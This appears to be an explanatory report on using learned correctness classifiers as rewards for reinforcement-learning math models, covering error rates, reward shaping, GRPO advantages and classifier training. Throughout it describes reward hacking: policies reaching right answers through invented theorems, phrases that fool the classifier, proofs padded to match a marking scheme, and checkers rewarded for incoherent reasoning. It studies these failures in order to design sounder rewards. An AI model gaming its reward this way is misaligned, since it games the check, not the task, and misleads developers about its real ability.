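# Learned correctness classifiers as reward models for mathematical reasoning

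## What a correctness classifier is and why it is used as a reward

A correctness classifier is a language model that reads a mathematical problem and a proposed solution and judges whether the solution is correct. Developers use these judgments to train a second language model, the policy, which writes the solutions. A solution judged correct receives a reward, and training makes rewarded solutions more likely. The classifier is most useful for proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, which have no final number that a simple program could compare with an answer key.

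The training method is reinforcement learning. The language model being trained, called the policy, receives a problem and samples several solutions, which differ because the model draws each next word from a probability distribution. Each solution gets a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-reward solutions more probable and low-reward solutions less probable, usually by comparing each solution with others for the same problem. The policy has no worked solutions to copy, so whatever it learns about correctness in this phase comes from the reward, including the reward's errors.

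### Answers and proofs

If the task is to find a number, the reward can come from an answer checker, a program that compares the final answer with a reference answer by fixed rules. The checker in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is typical. It takes the last expression that the policy put in a box, parses it as a number or a fraction, and tests whether it equals the reference, without checking the reasoning that led to it. *Proof-RM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics to how little effort it can take to check the answer to a very hard problem. The difference in difficulty between solving and checking is largest for multiple-choice questions, smaller for short expressions, where the program must recognise equivalent forms, and largely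 absent for full proofs.

A task such as "prove that the square root of 2 is irrational" states the conclusion, so a valid proof and a worthless one end with the same sentence, and a program that compares last lines would accept both. A grader has to read the argument and check that the theorems it cites are true and relevant, that their conditions hold, and that the steps combine to give the claim. Human experts can do this, but Yang and colleagues cite an estimate of hours of work and hundreds of dollars for a single olympiad-level problem. Serious mathematics usually requires proofs. At the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, four of the six problems were pure proof problems and the other two required a proof along with the answer.

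Even where an answer checker works, it relies on the assumption that a right answer usually needs a right derivation. Yang and colleagues describe policies that break this assumption by reaching the right number after generalizing from a handful of cases or invoking theorems that do not exist. Whether rewarding these solutions is an error depends on what the designer meant to reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, that if the reward is supposed to track valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is wrongly rewarded.

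Several research groups have rewritten proof problems as answer problems so that checking them still takes little computation. In IneqMath, a set of inequality problems, the answer is the best constant or the direction of the inequality. In DeepTheorem, it is whether a statement is true or false, and in MathConstruct, it is an object that the proof would have to construct. Yang and colleagues tested how often such answers can be guessed. An undergraduate with modest competition experience, who wrote no full proofs, scored 84% on IneqMath with one minute per problem, 70% on DeepTheorem with five minutes and 40% on MathConstruct with fifteen. Random guessing would get about half of a true-or-false test right, so the DeepTheorem score is less concerning than it looks. The IneqMath score is a more serious problem, and a policy trained on such answers could learn the same shortcuts.

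Formal proof is the other way to avoid needing a classifier, because a program can mechanically verify every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. Yang and colleagues object that formal proofs are hard to read and full of logical redundancy. Gupta and Joshi add that the Lean program certifies only the formal statement, so someone still has to check that it expresses the intended problem. For proofs in natural language, a classifier is the remaining option.

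### Two kinds of classifier, and the preference model they resemble

A discriminative classifier outputs a probability of correctness directly. A language model processes the problem and solution once, and a small added layer turns the model's internal state into a number between 0 and 1. A generative classifier writes out its checking step by step and then states a verdict. This uses more computation but produces text that a person can inspect. The checking may be flawed even when the verdict is right, because there are only two possible verdicts and a muddled check will often reach the correct one. Yang and colleagues suspect that this problem destabilised the training of their generative classifier.

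Both kinds differ from the reward models that developers built for chatbots. For those, people choose which of two responses they prefer, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score *r*. In the standard Bradley–Terry formulation, the probability that response *a* is preferred to response *b* is σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score for a given problem would change nothing. A score of 3 therefore has no fixed meaning, and no natural threshold separates right solutions from wrong ones. Every pair also has a preferred solution, even when both are wrong.

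The boundary with preference models is not always clear in practice, since some reward models for mathematics learn from correctness labels but keep the ranking formula. *AceMath* (2024) describes one trained on six candidate solutions per problem, some correct and some incorrect, with a loss that pushes the scores of the correct solutions above those of the incorrect ones. The resulting model ranks solutions, so a developer has to choose a cutoff to get a true-or-false verdict from it.

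### Two training loops

Readers easily confuse two separate rounds of training, partly because both can use reinforcement learning, and papers and practitioners then use the term "the reward" in both cases.

The classifier is trained first, on problems paired with solutions whose correctness is already known. It gives a verdict on each solution, and training moves its verdicts towards the known labels. Yang and colleagues do this with 20,904 labelled examples, most of them proofs. Their classifier writes a check and a verdict, and is rewarded when the verdict matches the label. The policy that writes solutions is not trained at this stage.

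In the second round, the policy is trained and the classifier usually stays fixed. The policy writes new proofs that have no labels, so the classifier's verdict is used instead. If the classifier accepts a false proof in the first round, the label exposes the mistake and training corrects it. In the second round, the same mistake rewards the policy, which gradually writes more proofs of that sort. The classifier's first-round accuracy was measured on existing proofs and doesn't cover the new ones the policy keeps producing.

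Training a correctness classifier and training a model on correctness rewards were at first done separately. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained verifiers to choose the best of several sampled solutions to school word problems, but did not use the verdicts to train the model that wrote the solutions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, was trained on correctness rewards without a learned classifier. Its developers used rule-based rewards for mathematics and avoided neural reward models because of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while true correctness stalls or falls. Gupta and Joshi credit DeepSeek-R1 with making this recipe popular and regard the choice of rules as sound. Developers returned to learned classifiers in late 2025, when they wanted to train models on proofs, which have no final answer for rules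 to compare.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a policy writes 100 proofs, of which 20 are correct, and a classifier judges them all.

| | Classifier accepts | Classifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Incorrect proofs | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of incorrect proofs that the classifier accepts, here 16 of 80, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of correct proofs that it rejects, here 2 of 20, or 10%. Recall is the share of correct proofs that it accepts, or one minus the false negative rate, here 18 of 20, or 90%.

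Precision is the fraction of accepted proofs that are correct. Of the 34 proofs that earn a reward, 18 are correct, so precision is 53%. Nearly half of the rewards go to false proofs, although the classifier rejects four in five false proofs. Precision depends on the policy as well as the classifier. If the policy improved until 80 of its 100 proofs were correct, the same error rates would give 72 rightly accepted proofs and 4 wrongly accepted ones, and precision would rise to 95%.

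The classifier in the table has a plain accuracy of 82%, but a classifier that rejected every proof would score 80%, because 80% of the proofs are incorrect. Balanced accuracy removes that advantage by averaging the accuracy on correct proofs (90%) and on incorrect ones (80%). The classifier in the table then scores 85%, and one that rejects everything scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

### Measured errors on final-answer problems

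Researchers can compare rule-based answer checkers and learned models directly on final-answer problems. The rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that these checkers have a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics and an average recall between 0.86 and 0.93. They also report an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct. This figure is a share of the rejected responses, not of the correct ones, so it is not a false negative rate, though it is sometimes cited as one.

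Many of the mistakes that answer checkers make come from trivial differences in how an answer is written. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve the meaning by construction, so any rejection is provably a mistake and needs no human review. Four common answer checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one of them, the default configuration of a widely used library, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures, and sometimes a full stop after the answer was enough to cause one. These are not error rates for real training, because policies do not produce such variants in the proportions that Xin generated. Xin also found that a program with a relative error tolerance of one in ten thousand accepts wrong answers. It accepts every answer that is off by one, but only when the reference is 10,000 or more.

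Cai and colleagues directly compared a rule-based checker with a language model acting as verifier. They counted each one's errors on answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematical model, to the 500 competition problems of the MATH-500 benchmark. The rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 52 correct ones, including 0.028672 where the reference was the equal fraction 448/15625. The language model made more errors of both kinds, and most of its errors were wrong answers it accepted. In one of these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had miscopied an alternating sum and then printed a long row of empty boxes.

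In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) found the opposite bias in the AceMath reward model. They tested it on about 1,500 solutions to school word problems from the GSM8K collection, half of them correct and half made incorrect by changing numbers. A second reward model was less biased.

| Study | Judge | Correct solutions rejected | Incorrect solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
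| Cai and colleagues | Rule-based checker | 52 (10.4% of all 500) | 0 |
| Cai and colleagues | Language model as verifier | 81 (16.2% of all 500) | 168 (33.6% of all 500) |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | AceMath-7B-RM | 39.2% of correct ones | 2.0% of incorrect ones |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | 32.4% of correct ones | 21.6% of incorrect ones |

The percentages in the upper two rows are shares of all 500 answers, so they understate the error rates as defined above, by a wide margin for the language-model verifier. At least 81 of the answers were correct, so at most 419 were incorrect, and the verifier's 168 false acceptances give a false positive rate of at least 40%. Whatever the true split between correct and incorrect answers, the two counts together limit its balanced accuracy to about 52%, barely better than chance. The answers are a single batch from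 one base model, and some are degenerate text. Cai and colleagues do not name the verifier behind the counts, though the language-model verifier in their training runs is TinyV, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The result shows that a learned verifier can be this inaccurate, but it is poor evidence about how a large, carefully trained classifier would perform.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from such contrasts that the direction of the errors depends more on what a checker tests and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model. The AceMath figures fit that conclusion, with two reservations. AceMath produces a score, which El Mansouri and colleagues turned into a verdict with a cutoff. A lower cutoff would have accepted more correct solutions and more incorrect ones, so the direction of the errors depends partly on the cutoff they chose. The incorrect solutions were also artificial,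 made by changing a number, which tends to leave a visible break in the arithmetic. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to see, in which case 2.0% understates the model's error rate on incorrect solutions.

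## How a true-or-false verdict becomes a training reward

The algorithm that trains the policy needs a number for each solution, and there are several ways to get one from a classifier. The choice matters because the algorithm compares the numbers within a group of solutions and rescales them, so a tiny difference in score can cause a large change to the policy.

### Rewards from a discriminative classifier

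A discriminative classifier computes a score *s*, which can be any number, and turns it into a probability of correctness *p* = σ(*s*), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. Every training example has a label *y*, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

For a correct proof, only the first term counts. The loss is 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and 2.30 when *p* is 0.1, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training. The loss also discourages overconfidence. If the classifier cannot tell a set of proofs apart and 70% of them are correct, its loss is lowest when it gives each one a *p* of 0.7. At least on proofs like those in the training data, a well-trained *p* can therefore be read as the probability that a proof is correct, whereas a preference score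 has no such fixed meaning.

The simplest reward is *p* itself, often called a soft reward. The reward can also be the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which equals the score *s* and has no upper limit. The two differ most at the extremes. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to *p*, but it adds 2.3 to the log-odds, slightly more than going from 0.5 to 0.9 does. Under a log-odds reward, the policy can keep gaining from proofs the classifier already accepts by raising the classifier's confidence in them. A binary reward, which is 1 when *p* exceeds a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise, removes that gain.

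### Moving the threshold

The threshold determines which kind of error the classifier makes more often. The table assumes that the classifier in the earlier example of 100 proofs had a threshold of 0.5, and adds invented figures for three other thresholds.

| Threshold | Correct proofs accepted (of 20) | Incorrect proofs accepted (of 80) | False negative rate | False positive rate | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
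|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 | 32 | 5% | 40% | 37% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 16 | 10% | 20% | 53% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 14 | 4 | 30% | 5% | 78% | 83% |
| 0.95 | 8 | 1 | 60% | 1% | 89% | 69% |

The numbers are made up, but for any classifier, raising the threshold can only remove proofs from the accepted set, so the false positive rate never rises and the false negative rate never falls. Going from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 12 false acceptances but also rejects 4 more correct proofs. Precision improves a lot while balanced accuracy gets slightly worse, so a developer who tunes the threshold for balanced accuracy will not get the highest precision. At 0.95, nearly every reward goes to a correct proof, but only 9 proofs in 100 receive one. The report later uses the theory of noisy rewards to consider which error harms the policy more.

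### Rewards from a generative classifier

A generative classifier is a language model that ends its output with a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect", and it assigns a probability to each possible verdict. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses both the verdict and its probability as rewards. Its classifier reads a reference answer and the last step of a solution, then prints 1 or 0 without any written reasoning. The binary reward is one sampled verdict, and the soft reward is the probability of printing 1. If that probability is 0.7, the soft reward is always 0.7, while the binary reward equals 1 for 70% of samples and 0 for the rest. The two rewards have the same average, but sampling adds noise to the binary one.

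The probability that the classifier assigns to the word "correct" is less informative when it writes out its checking first. Once it has described a fatal error, it assigns "correct" almost no probability, even though it might have missed the error in another check of the same proof. To find out how often the classifier would accept a proof, the developer has to run several checks and combine the verdicts.

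Suppose the classifier's checks are independent, and it accepts a particular false proof in 20% of them and a particular sound proof in 90%. The rule for combining three checks then strongly affects how often each proof is accepted.

| Rule | Chance that the false proof earns a reward of 1 | Chance that the sound proof earns a reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 20% | 90% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 97.2% |
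| Minimum of three (all must accept) | 0.8% | 72.9% |

Averaging three verdicts leaves the expected rewards at 0.2 and 0.9 but reduces the random variation around them. Taking the majority helps with both proofs because the classifier is right about each more than half the time. But if it accepted a false proof in 60% of checks, a majority of three would accept that proof 65% of the time. Taking the minimum works like a high threshold, giving fewer false positives but more false negatives, and one of the training systems described later uses it.

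The assumption that repeated checks make independent errors is weak. A classifier that cannot detect that a cited lemma is false will miss the error in every check. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, used together as judges, were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Running one model several times also brings modest gains. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had OpenAI's o3 model score proofs from 0 to 7. A single run differed from the experts' score by 0.98 points on average, and the median of five runs differed by 0.93. On the easier task of matching final answers, Su and colleagues found that extra votes hardly changed the agreement with a second model, so they used a single vote.

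### From rewards to advantages

Most of the training runs in this field use GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, or a close variant. The policy writes *K* solutions to one problem, and the algorithm gives solution *i* an advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the *K* rewards) / (standard deviation of the *K* rewards + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates the standard deviation with *K* in the denominator instead of *K* − 1.

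If the classifier accepts two of eight proofs, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each accepted proof has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each rejected proof has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm multiplies each advantage by the direction in parameter space that would make that proof more probable, and averages the results. The policy becomes more likely to write proofs like the two accepted ones and less likely to write proofs like the other six.

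The formula uses only the verdicts, not whether the proofs are actually correct. If one of the two accepted proofs is false, it still gets +1.73, and if one of the six rejected proofs is sound, it still gets −0.58. *MulFeRL* (2026) proves a general version of this for binary rewards. Ignoring regularization, each update raises the average log-probability of accepted solutions relative to rejected ones.

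How strongly a proof affects the training update depends on the share *a* of proofs in its group that the classifier accepts. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) uses the advantage (*r* − *a*)/√(*a*(1 − *a*)), where *r* is 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for a rejected one.

| Accepted, of eight | Advantage of an accepted proof | Advantage of a rejected proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
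| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When the classifier accepts only one proof in a group, that proof gets the most weight, which causes trouble on very hard problems. Suppose the policy cannot solve a problem, and the classifier accepts each false proof independently with probability 20%. It will then accept at least one of the eight proofs in 83% of groups. In each of those groups, the policy learns to write more proofs like the accepted ones, even though they are all false.

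When the classifier gives all eight proofs the same verdict, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group contributes nothing. This happens often even with a perfect classifier. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 66% of groups. Sampling more attempts makes such groups less common. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write olympiad proofs with 16 attempts per problem, after finding that this left only 2–3% of its problems without a successful attempt. Problems that the starting model never solved, or solved at least 70% of the time, had already been removed.

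Gupta and Joshi describe two variants of GRPO that change this step. DAPO discards groups in which all rewards are equal, so they don't take up space in a batch. Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, which would make the advantages in the worked example +0.75 and −0.25.

### The KL penalty

Over many updates the policy can drift far from the model it started as, and its proofs can drift away from the kind on which the classifier was accurate. Many training runs therefore subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Su and colleagues first standardise the reward and then subtract

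β × log(probability of the solution under the policy / probability under the starting model),

with β set to 0.01. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own solutions is the KL divergence. Making a solution more likely than it was at the start costs reward, and the cost grows with the change.

The KL penalty is the same for a new proof technique and a new trick if both change the policy's probabilities by the same amount, and the trick may need a smaller change. Suppose training makes one opening phrase 1,000 times more likely and doesn't change the rest of the solution. The penalty is 0.01 × log 1,000, or about 0.07, which is small compared with an advantage of 1.73. If instead every word of a 5,000-word proof becomes 2% more likely, the penalty is about 1. A KL penalty of this size would do little to discourage a short phrase that fools the classifier, although it could slow a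 thorough change of style.

GRPO also limits policy changes through clipping. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) explains that clipping keeps the new policy's probabilities within a fixed ratio of those from the previous iteration. This limits each step, but many small steps can still move the policy far from where it started. The KL penalty ties the policy to a fixed starting point, but some recent runs leave it out. Qu and colleagues used none, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training with no effective KL penalty.

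### The dispute over binary and graded rewards

A binary reward gives a proof with one small gap the same score as a page of nonsense. This does the most harm on hard problems, where complete proofs are rare. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports an extreme case from outside mathematics. Under a pass-or-fail reward, only 21 of 6,000 answers received any reward, and answers that scored 0.92 out of 1 on the rubric received none.

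Qu and colleagues chose graded rewards for this reason. A language model writes a seven-point marking scheme for each problem, and a second language model applies it to each proof. In their example, one point goes to an inequality, four to showing that a sequence is bounded and two to showing that it is periodic. The scheme also lists claims that earn no points and flaws that cap the score. Suppose eight attempts score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 5. A binary reward for complete proofs would be zero for all eight, so the policy would learn nothing from them. The graded rewards have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.58, so the best attempt has an advantage of +2.53 and the four worst have −0.63. Training on these rewards pushes the policy to write more proofs like the best attempt, even though that proof is incomplete.

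The best-known evidence for grading proofs comes from ProofGrader, an evaluator that Ma and colleagues built. It uses o3 without further training, prompting it with a reference solution and a marking scheme, collecting five scores from 0 to 7 and taking the median. They tested it by best-of-16 selection, in which an evaluator picks the proof it scores highest out of 16. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems from 2025, and human experts graded all 464.

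| Who picks the proof | Average expert score of the picked proofs (of 7) |
|---|---|
| Naive binary evaluator | 2.48 |
| ProofGrader | 4.14 |
| Human experts | 4.62 |

The large gap between 2.48 and 4.14 overstates what finer grades achieve on their own. The conference poster by Ma and colleagues lists two binary evaluators, one with a reference solution and one without. Neither had the marking scheme, whereas ProofGrader used the scheme and combined five runs. Such context matters, as o3's average grading error fell from 1.68 points without any to 0.96 with the reference solution and the scheme. Ma and colleagues still report that the binary evaluators performed much worse than the graded ones.

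Selection is also a harder test of a binary evaluator than training is. If the evaluator accepts five of 16 proofs, it has no basis for choosing among them, and a proof scoring 5 may be selected over one scoring 7. Training does not require a single choice, because the algorithm makes all five proofs more likely. Whether that is harmful depends on the standard the developer wants. The poster describes a proof from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad that an expert scored 6 out of 7 and the binary evaluator rejected, citing an incorrect inequality and a false auxiliary claim. Ma and colleagues present this as the loss of a nearly correct proof. If both objections are accurate, a developer who wants valid proofs might prefer the rejection.

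### Noise and exploitation

Supporters of binary rewards worry that small differences in score may be noise, and GRPO makes this worse by dividing by the standard deviation. If the classifier gives seven of eight sound proofs *p* = 0.97 and the eighth *p* = 0.98, and ε is negligible, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, the same as if the classifier had accepted one proof and rejected seven. With a threshold of 0.5, all eight would get a reward of 1, so every advantage would be zero and the group would not affect training. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, would also avoid most of the problem, with advantages of about +0.009 and −0.001.

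Graded scores for proofs are noisy. Qu and colleagues evaluated graders by their advantages, the scores minus each problem's average, because a grader that is one point too generous on every proof does no harm in GRPO. The advantages from their chosen grader still differed from the reference advantages by about 1.2 points on average. A proof that scores one point higher than another may therefore not be better, though one that scores five points higher probably is.

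Partial credit also gives the policy more ways to earn reward without solving the problem. When Ma and colleagues inspected proofs on which ProofGrader disagreed with the experts, they found that it tended to give too much credit to solutions that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used advanced mathematical tools, even when the central claims were false. A policy trained on such scores could learn to address every item in the marking scheme without proving anything. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, favours continuous rewards on hard problems but advises rewarding intermediate steps only where each one can be checked independently, a condition that is hard to meet in mathematical prose.

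*Physics-R1* (2026) reports a related problem from training on physics questions. When every answer in a group was wrong, a reward with five components still ranked them, partly by their formatting. *Physics-R1* recommends a binary reward, which gives no signal in such a group. Its second argument for binary rewards is that they give the advantages a variance of exactly 1, the maximum possible. This argument is weaker, because dividing by the standard deviation gives that variance for any rewards that are not all equal.

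A threshold removes the gain from small improvements in score, but a false proof that scores above it still earns the full reward. A threshold can also make some changes in the policy harder to notice. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) treats each verdict as a hidden score compared with a cutoff. If training stretches all the scores away from the cutoff or squeezes them towards it, no verdict changes, and a developer who sees only verdicts cannot detect the shift. Cole proves that adding a third grade, such as 0.5 for "partially met", is enough to reveal the shift if the scores follow a normal distribution. However, even a finer scale cannot distinguish real improvement from a change in style that raises each criterion's score in proportion to how strongly that criterion responds to real quality. Cole constructed these cases by hand, and searches among ordinary outputs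 found no exact example, so the result shows that verdicts could miss such changes, but not how often they do.

Some designs avoid choosing between the two. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* uses a yes-or-no verdict on each item of a medical rubric and adds the verdicts up with weights to produce a graded reward. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, instead have the reward model compare several solutions. This suits an algorithm that uses only relative rewards, but it brings back a weakness of preference models, because one solution can still receive a higher reward than the others when all of them are wrong. Ma and colleagues also tried pairwise comparison in the best-of-16 test, and even a full tournament of 120 comparisons per problem picked worse proofs than ProofGrader did.

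### Direct comparisons

Both sides have plausible arguments, so the most useful evidence comes from training runs that differ only in the reward. Su and colleagues compared binary and soft rewards from their 7-billion-parameter classifier, using three training algorithms. They tested the resulting policies on 9,000 school mathematics questions and 6,000 college-level questions from many subjects.

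| Training algorithm | Mathematics, binary | Mathematics, soft | Many subjects, binary | Many subjects, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 62.5% | 62.2% | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.0% | 61.3% | 29.1% | 29.0% |
| RLOO | 63.0% | 62.9% | 28.1% | 30.0% |

On mathematics the soft reward was never ahead, but the differences were all under one point, about what chance could produce with the limited number of test questions. Su and colleagues suggest that the classifier's probabilities for mathematical answers are so close to 0 or 1 that the two rewards are almost the same. On the mixed subjects, where matching an answer to the reference is harder, the soft reward was ahead by 3.9 points under one algorithm and 1.9 under another, but had no advantage under the third. Results on these subjects were similarly uneven with a 72-billion-parameter classifier, with the soft reward ahead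 by 3.7 and 2.2 points and behind by 1.5.

In the same experiments, Su and colleagues replaced a rule that looks for the reference answer in the solution with a graded reward based on word overlap. The mathematics score under REINFORCE fell from 57.2% to 41.7%, probably because extra words in a correct answer lower the overlap. How well a graded reward works depends on what it measures. With a better-suited overlap measure, *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) found almost no difference on question answering, with an average of 48.2 for the graded reward and 48.0 for the binary one.

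Formal proofs in Lean allow binary and graded rewards to be compared without noise in the partial credit being an issue. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter prover solved 55.3% of a standard test set after training on whole-proof verdicts alone, and 56.3% when the reward also covered individual steps. On a second test set, the figures were 16.8% and 17.6%. These gains are small, about the size of the reported uncertainty. The results may differ for natural-language proofs, because their graders are much noisier and complete proofs are rarer. None of these experiments trained a policy on natural-language proofs, so the evidence for choosing between binary and graded rewards is still indirect in the case where the dispute matters most.

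## How the classifiers are trained

Training a classifier to judge proofs takes thousands of proofs whose correctness is already known, and these are scarce. Published solutions are mostly correct and concise, few collections contain proofs with subtle errors, and expert labels are expensive. To train Proof-RM, Yang and colleagues had language models write most of the proofs and label them, and had people check samples. A later version of their paper calls the classifier ProofVerifier.

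### Writing varied proofs

The first proofs were existing solutions to competition problems, some official and some from schools or students. The problems came from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, the Putnam competition for undergraduates, and OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad problems with some easier ones from China's college entrance exam. Four language models (DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.1, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) then produced more proofs using four methods.

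| Method | What the model receives | What the model does | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | Problem and proof | Rewrites the proof in its own style | Mostly correct, sometimes with a flawed step |
| Proof | Problem only | Writes a proof from scratch | Common ideas, with missed cases or invented theorems |
| Mask completion | Problem and a proof with key steps removed | Fills in the missing steps | Reads like the original, with errors that are hard to notice |
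| Augment | Problem and proof | Changes the wording or the language | As correct or incorrect as the original |

Varying the training proofs makes shortcuts less useful to a classifier. If every correct proof were an official solution and every incorrect one came from a language model, the classifier could label them correctly by recognising the style. Mask completion makes this harder by putting a model's mistakes inside an otherwise human solution. In one example, two players take turns writing S or O on a strip of 2,000 squares, and the first to spell SOS wins. The second player can win by building a trap, which is two S's with two empty squares between them. The filled-in proof fails because it contains no method for building a trap, only the assertion that a strip this long will eventually allow one. Proofs that a model writes from scratch often contain cruder errors, such as citing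 a theorem that may not exist.

Yang and colleagues also added some problems with short answers and some deliberately useless proofs, including refusals.

### Labels from models, audits by people

DeepSeek-R1 checked each proof three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked it once each. The prompts included an instruction to report any error in detail and a list of kinds of error that are easy to miss. A proof entered the training set only if all five verdicts agreed.

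Yang and colleagues then checked these labels slice by slice. A slice contains the proofs that one model wrote by one method for problems from one source. Human reviewers judged a sample of each slice, which grew in three stages from 0.5% to 1% to 2.5% of its proofs, and compared their judgments with the models' labels. Yang and colleagues discarded the whole slice if agreement fell below 75% at the first stage, 80% at the second or 90% at the third. Otherwise, its proofs kept the models' labels. The final training set has 20,904 labelled examples from 28 combinations of source, method and model. Collecting it took about 100 hours, which Yang and colleagues estimate is less than a tenth of the time needed to check every proof by hand.

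Their published audit covers 30 slices, of which 18 passed.

| Method | Slices audited | Slices kept |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 10 | 8 |
| Rephrase | 9 | 6 |
| Mask completion | 11 | 4 |

In the 18 accepted slices, agreement with the reviewers averaged 94.3%. The published counts, added together, show that reviewers upheld about 95% of the "correct" labels and 93% of the "incorrect" ones. These figures are probably a little high, because the same samples decided which slices to keep. With only about 22 proofs compared per accepted slice, a slice with a true agreement of 85% would still reach 90% in the sample about a third of the time.

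The audit was necessary because five matching verdicts can all be wrong. In one slice of rephrased olympiad proofs by GPT-5-mini, the models unanimously rejected 13 proofs, and the reviewers found nine of them sound. Dropping that slice avoided the bad labels, but the filtering also leaves the training set with fewer hard proofs, which a classifier most needs to train on. Mask completion produces the subtlest errors, and its slices failed the audit most often. Requiring unanimity also removes hard cases, since models are more likely to disagree about them.

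The labels may also miss the same errors as the classifier. The classifier started from Qwen3 models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on its outputs, and DeepSeek-R1 also supplied three of the five checks. If DeepSeek-R1 routinely misses some kind of error, the starting model may miss it too, and the labels will not correct this. Even if another checker flags the error, the proof is left out instead of being labelled incorrect.

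### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The classifier writes eight checks of each proof, and a check earns a reward if its verdict matches the label. The training algorithm is GSPO, a relative of GRPO that Yang and colleagues found more stable. Training steadily improved the classifier's accuracy, but the reward has a serious weakness because it depends only on the verdict, so a check with muddled reasoning can still earn it.

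Suppose six of eight checks correctly reject a false proof. Two of them find the real error, three object to steps that are sound, and one is gibberish followed by the word "False". The GRPO formula gives all six an advantage of +0.58, so training makes the gibberish more likely, just as it does the two good checks. Careful checking still gets a higher average reward over many proofs if it gives more right verdicts, but individual rewards do little to distinguish it from luck.

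Yang and colleagues believe that this weakness caused some of their training runs to collapse. Accuracy suddenly dropped, and the length of the checks changed sharply. Just before a collapse, the checks often became incoherent, though their verdicts could still be right. One check contained repeated deliberation about whether to print "True" or "False", mentions of several steps of the proof without any analysis, and a complaint that the proof was messy, but it correctly rejected the proof. Because the verdict was correct, a reward based on the verdict alone would reinforce all of this text.

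To fix this, they had a second model, DeepSeek-V3.1, read each check for repeated words, loops, hasty conclusions and irrelevant text, and told it to ignore the mathematics. Any check it flagged counted as a failure, even if the verdict was right. In one stretch of training, it flagged between 0.6% and 2% of checks. Calling the second model added about 20% to the training time and cost around $200 over a run of roughly 400 steps.

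A manual inspection of about 50 flagged checks found that more than 96% were correctly flagged. Of 50 checks that passed, two (4%) should have been flagged. If 4% is typical, the second model missed more incoherent checks than it caught, though 50 checks are too few to be sure. Yang and colleagues report that the second model prevented frequent collapses, so catching some of the incoherent checks may be enough. It cannot catch a fluent check that rejects a proof for an error the proof doesn't contain.

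### Controlling the length of the checks

Another source of instability was how the training algorithm weights each token (a word or part of a word). GRPO and GSPO average over the tokens in each check before averaging over checks, so every check has the same total weight and each token in a short check counts for more. In Yang and colleagues' runs, this made the checks much shorter and their conclusions hasty. DAPO gives every token the same weight, so long checks have more influence. With DAPO, the checks grew longer and became indecisive and repetitive.

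The solution was to mix the two rules. If *N* is the number of checks and |*o*ᵢ| is the length of check *i* in tokens, then each token in check *i* has the weight

η/(*N*|*o*ᵢ|) + (1 − η)/Σⱼ|*o*ⱼ|

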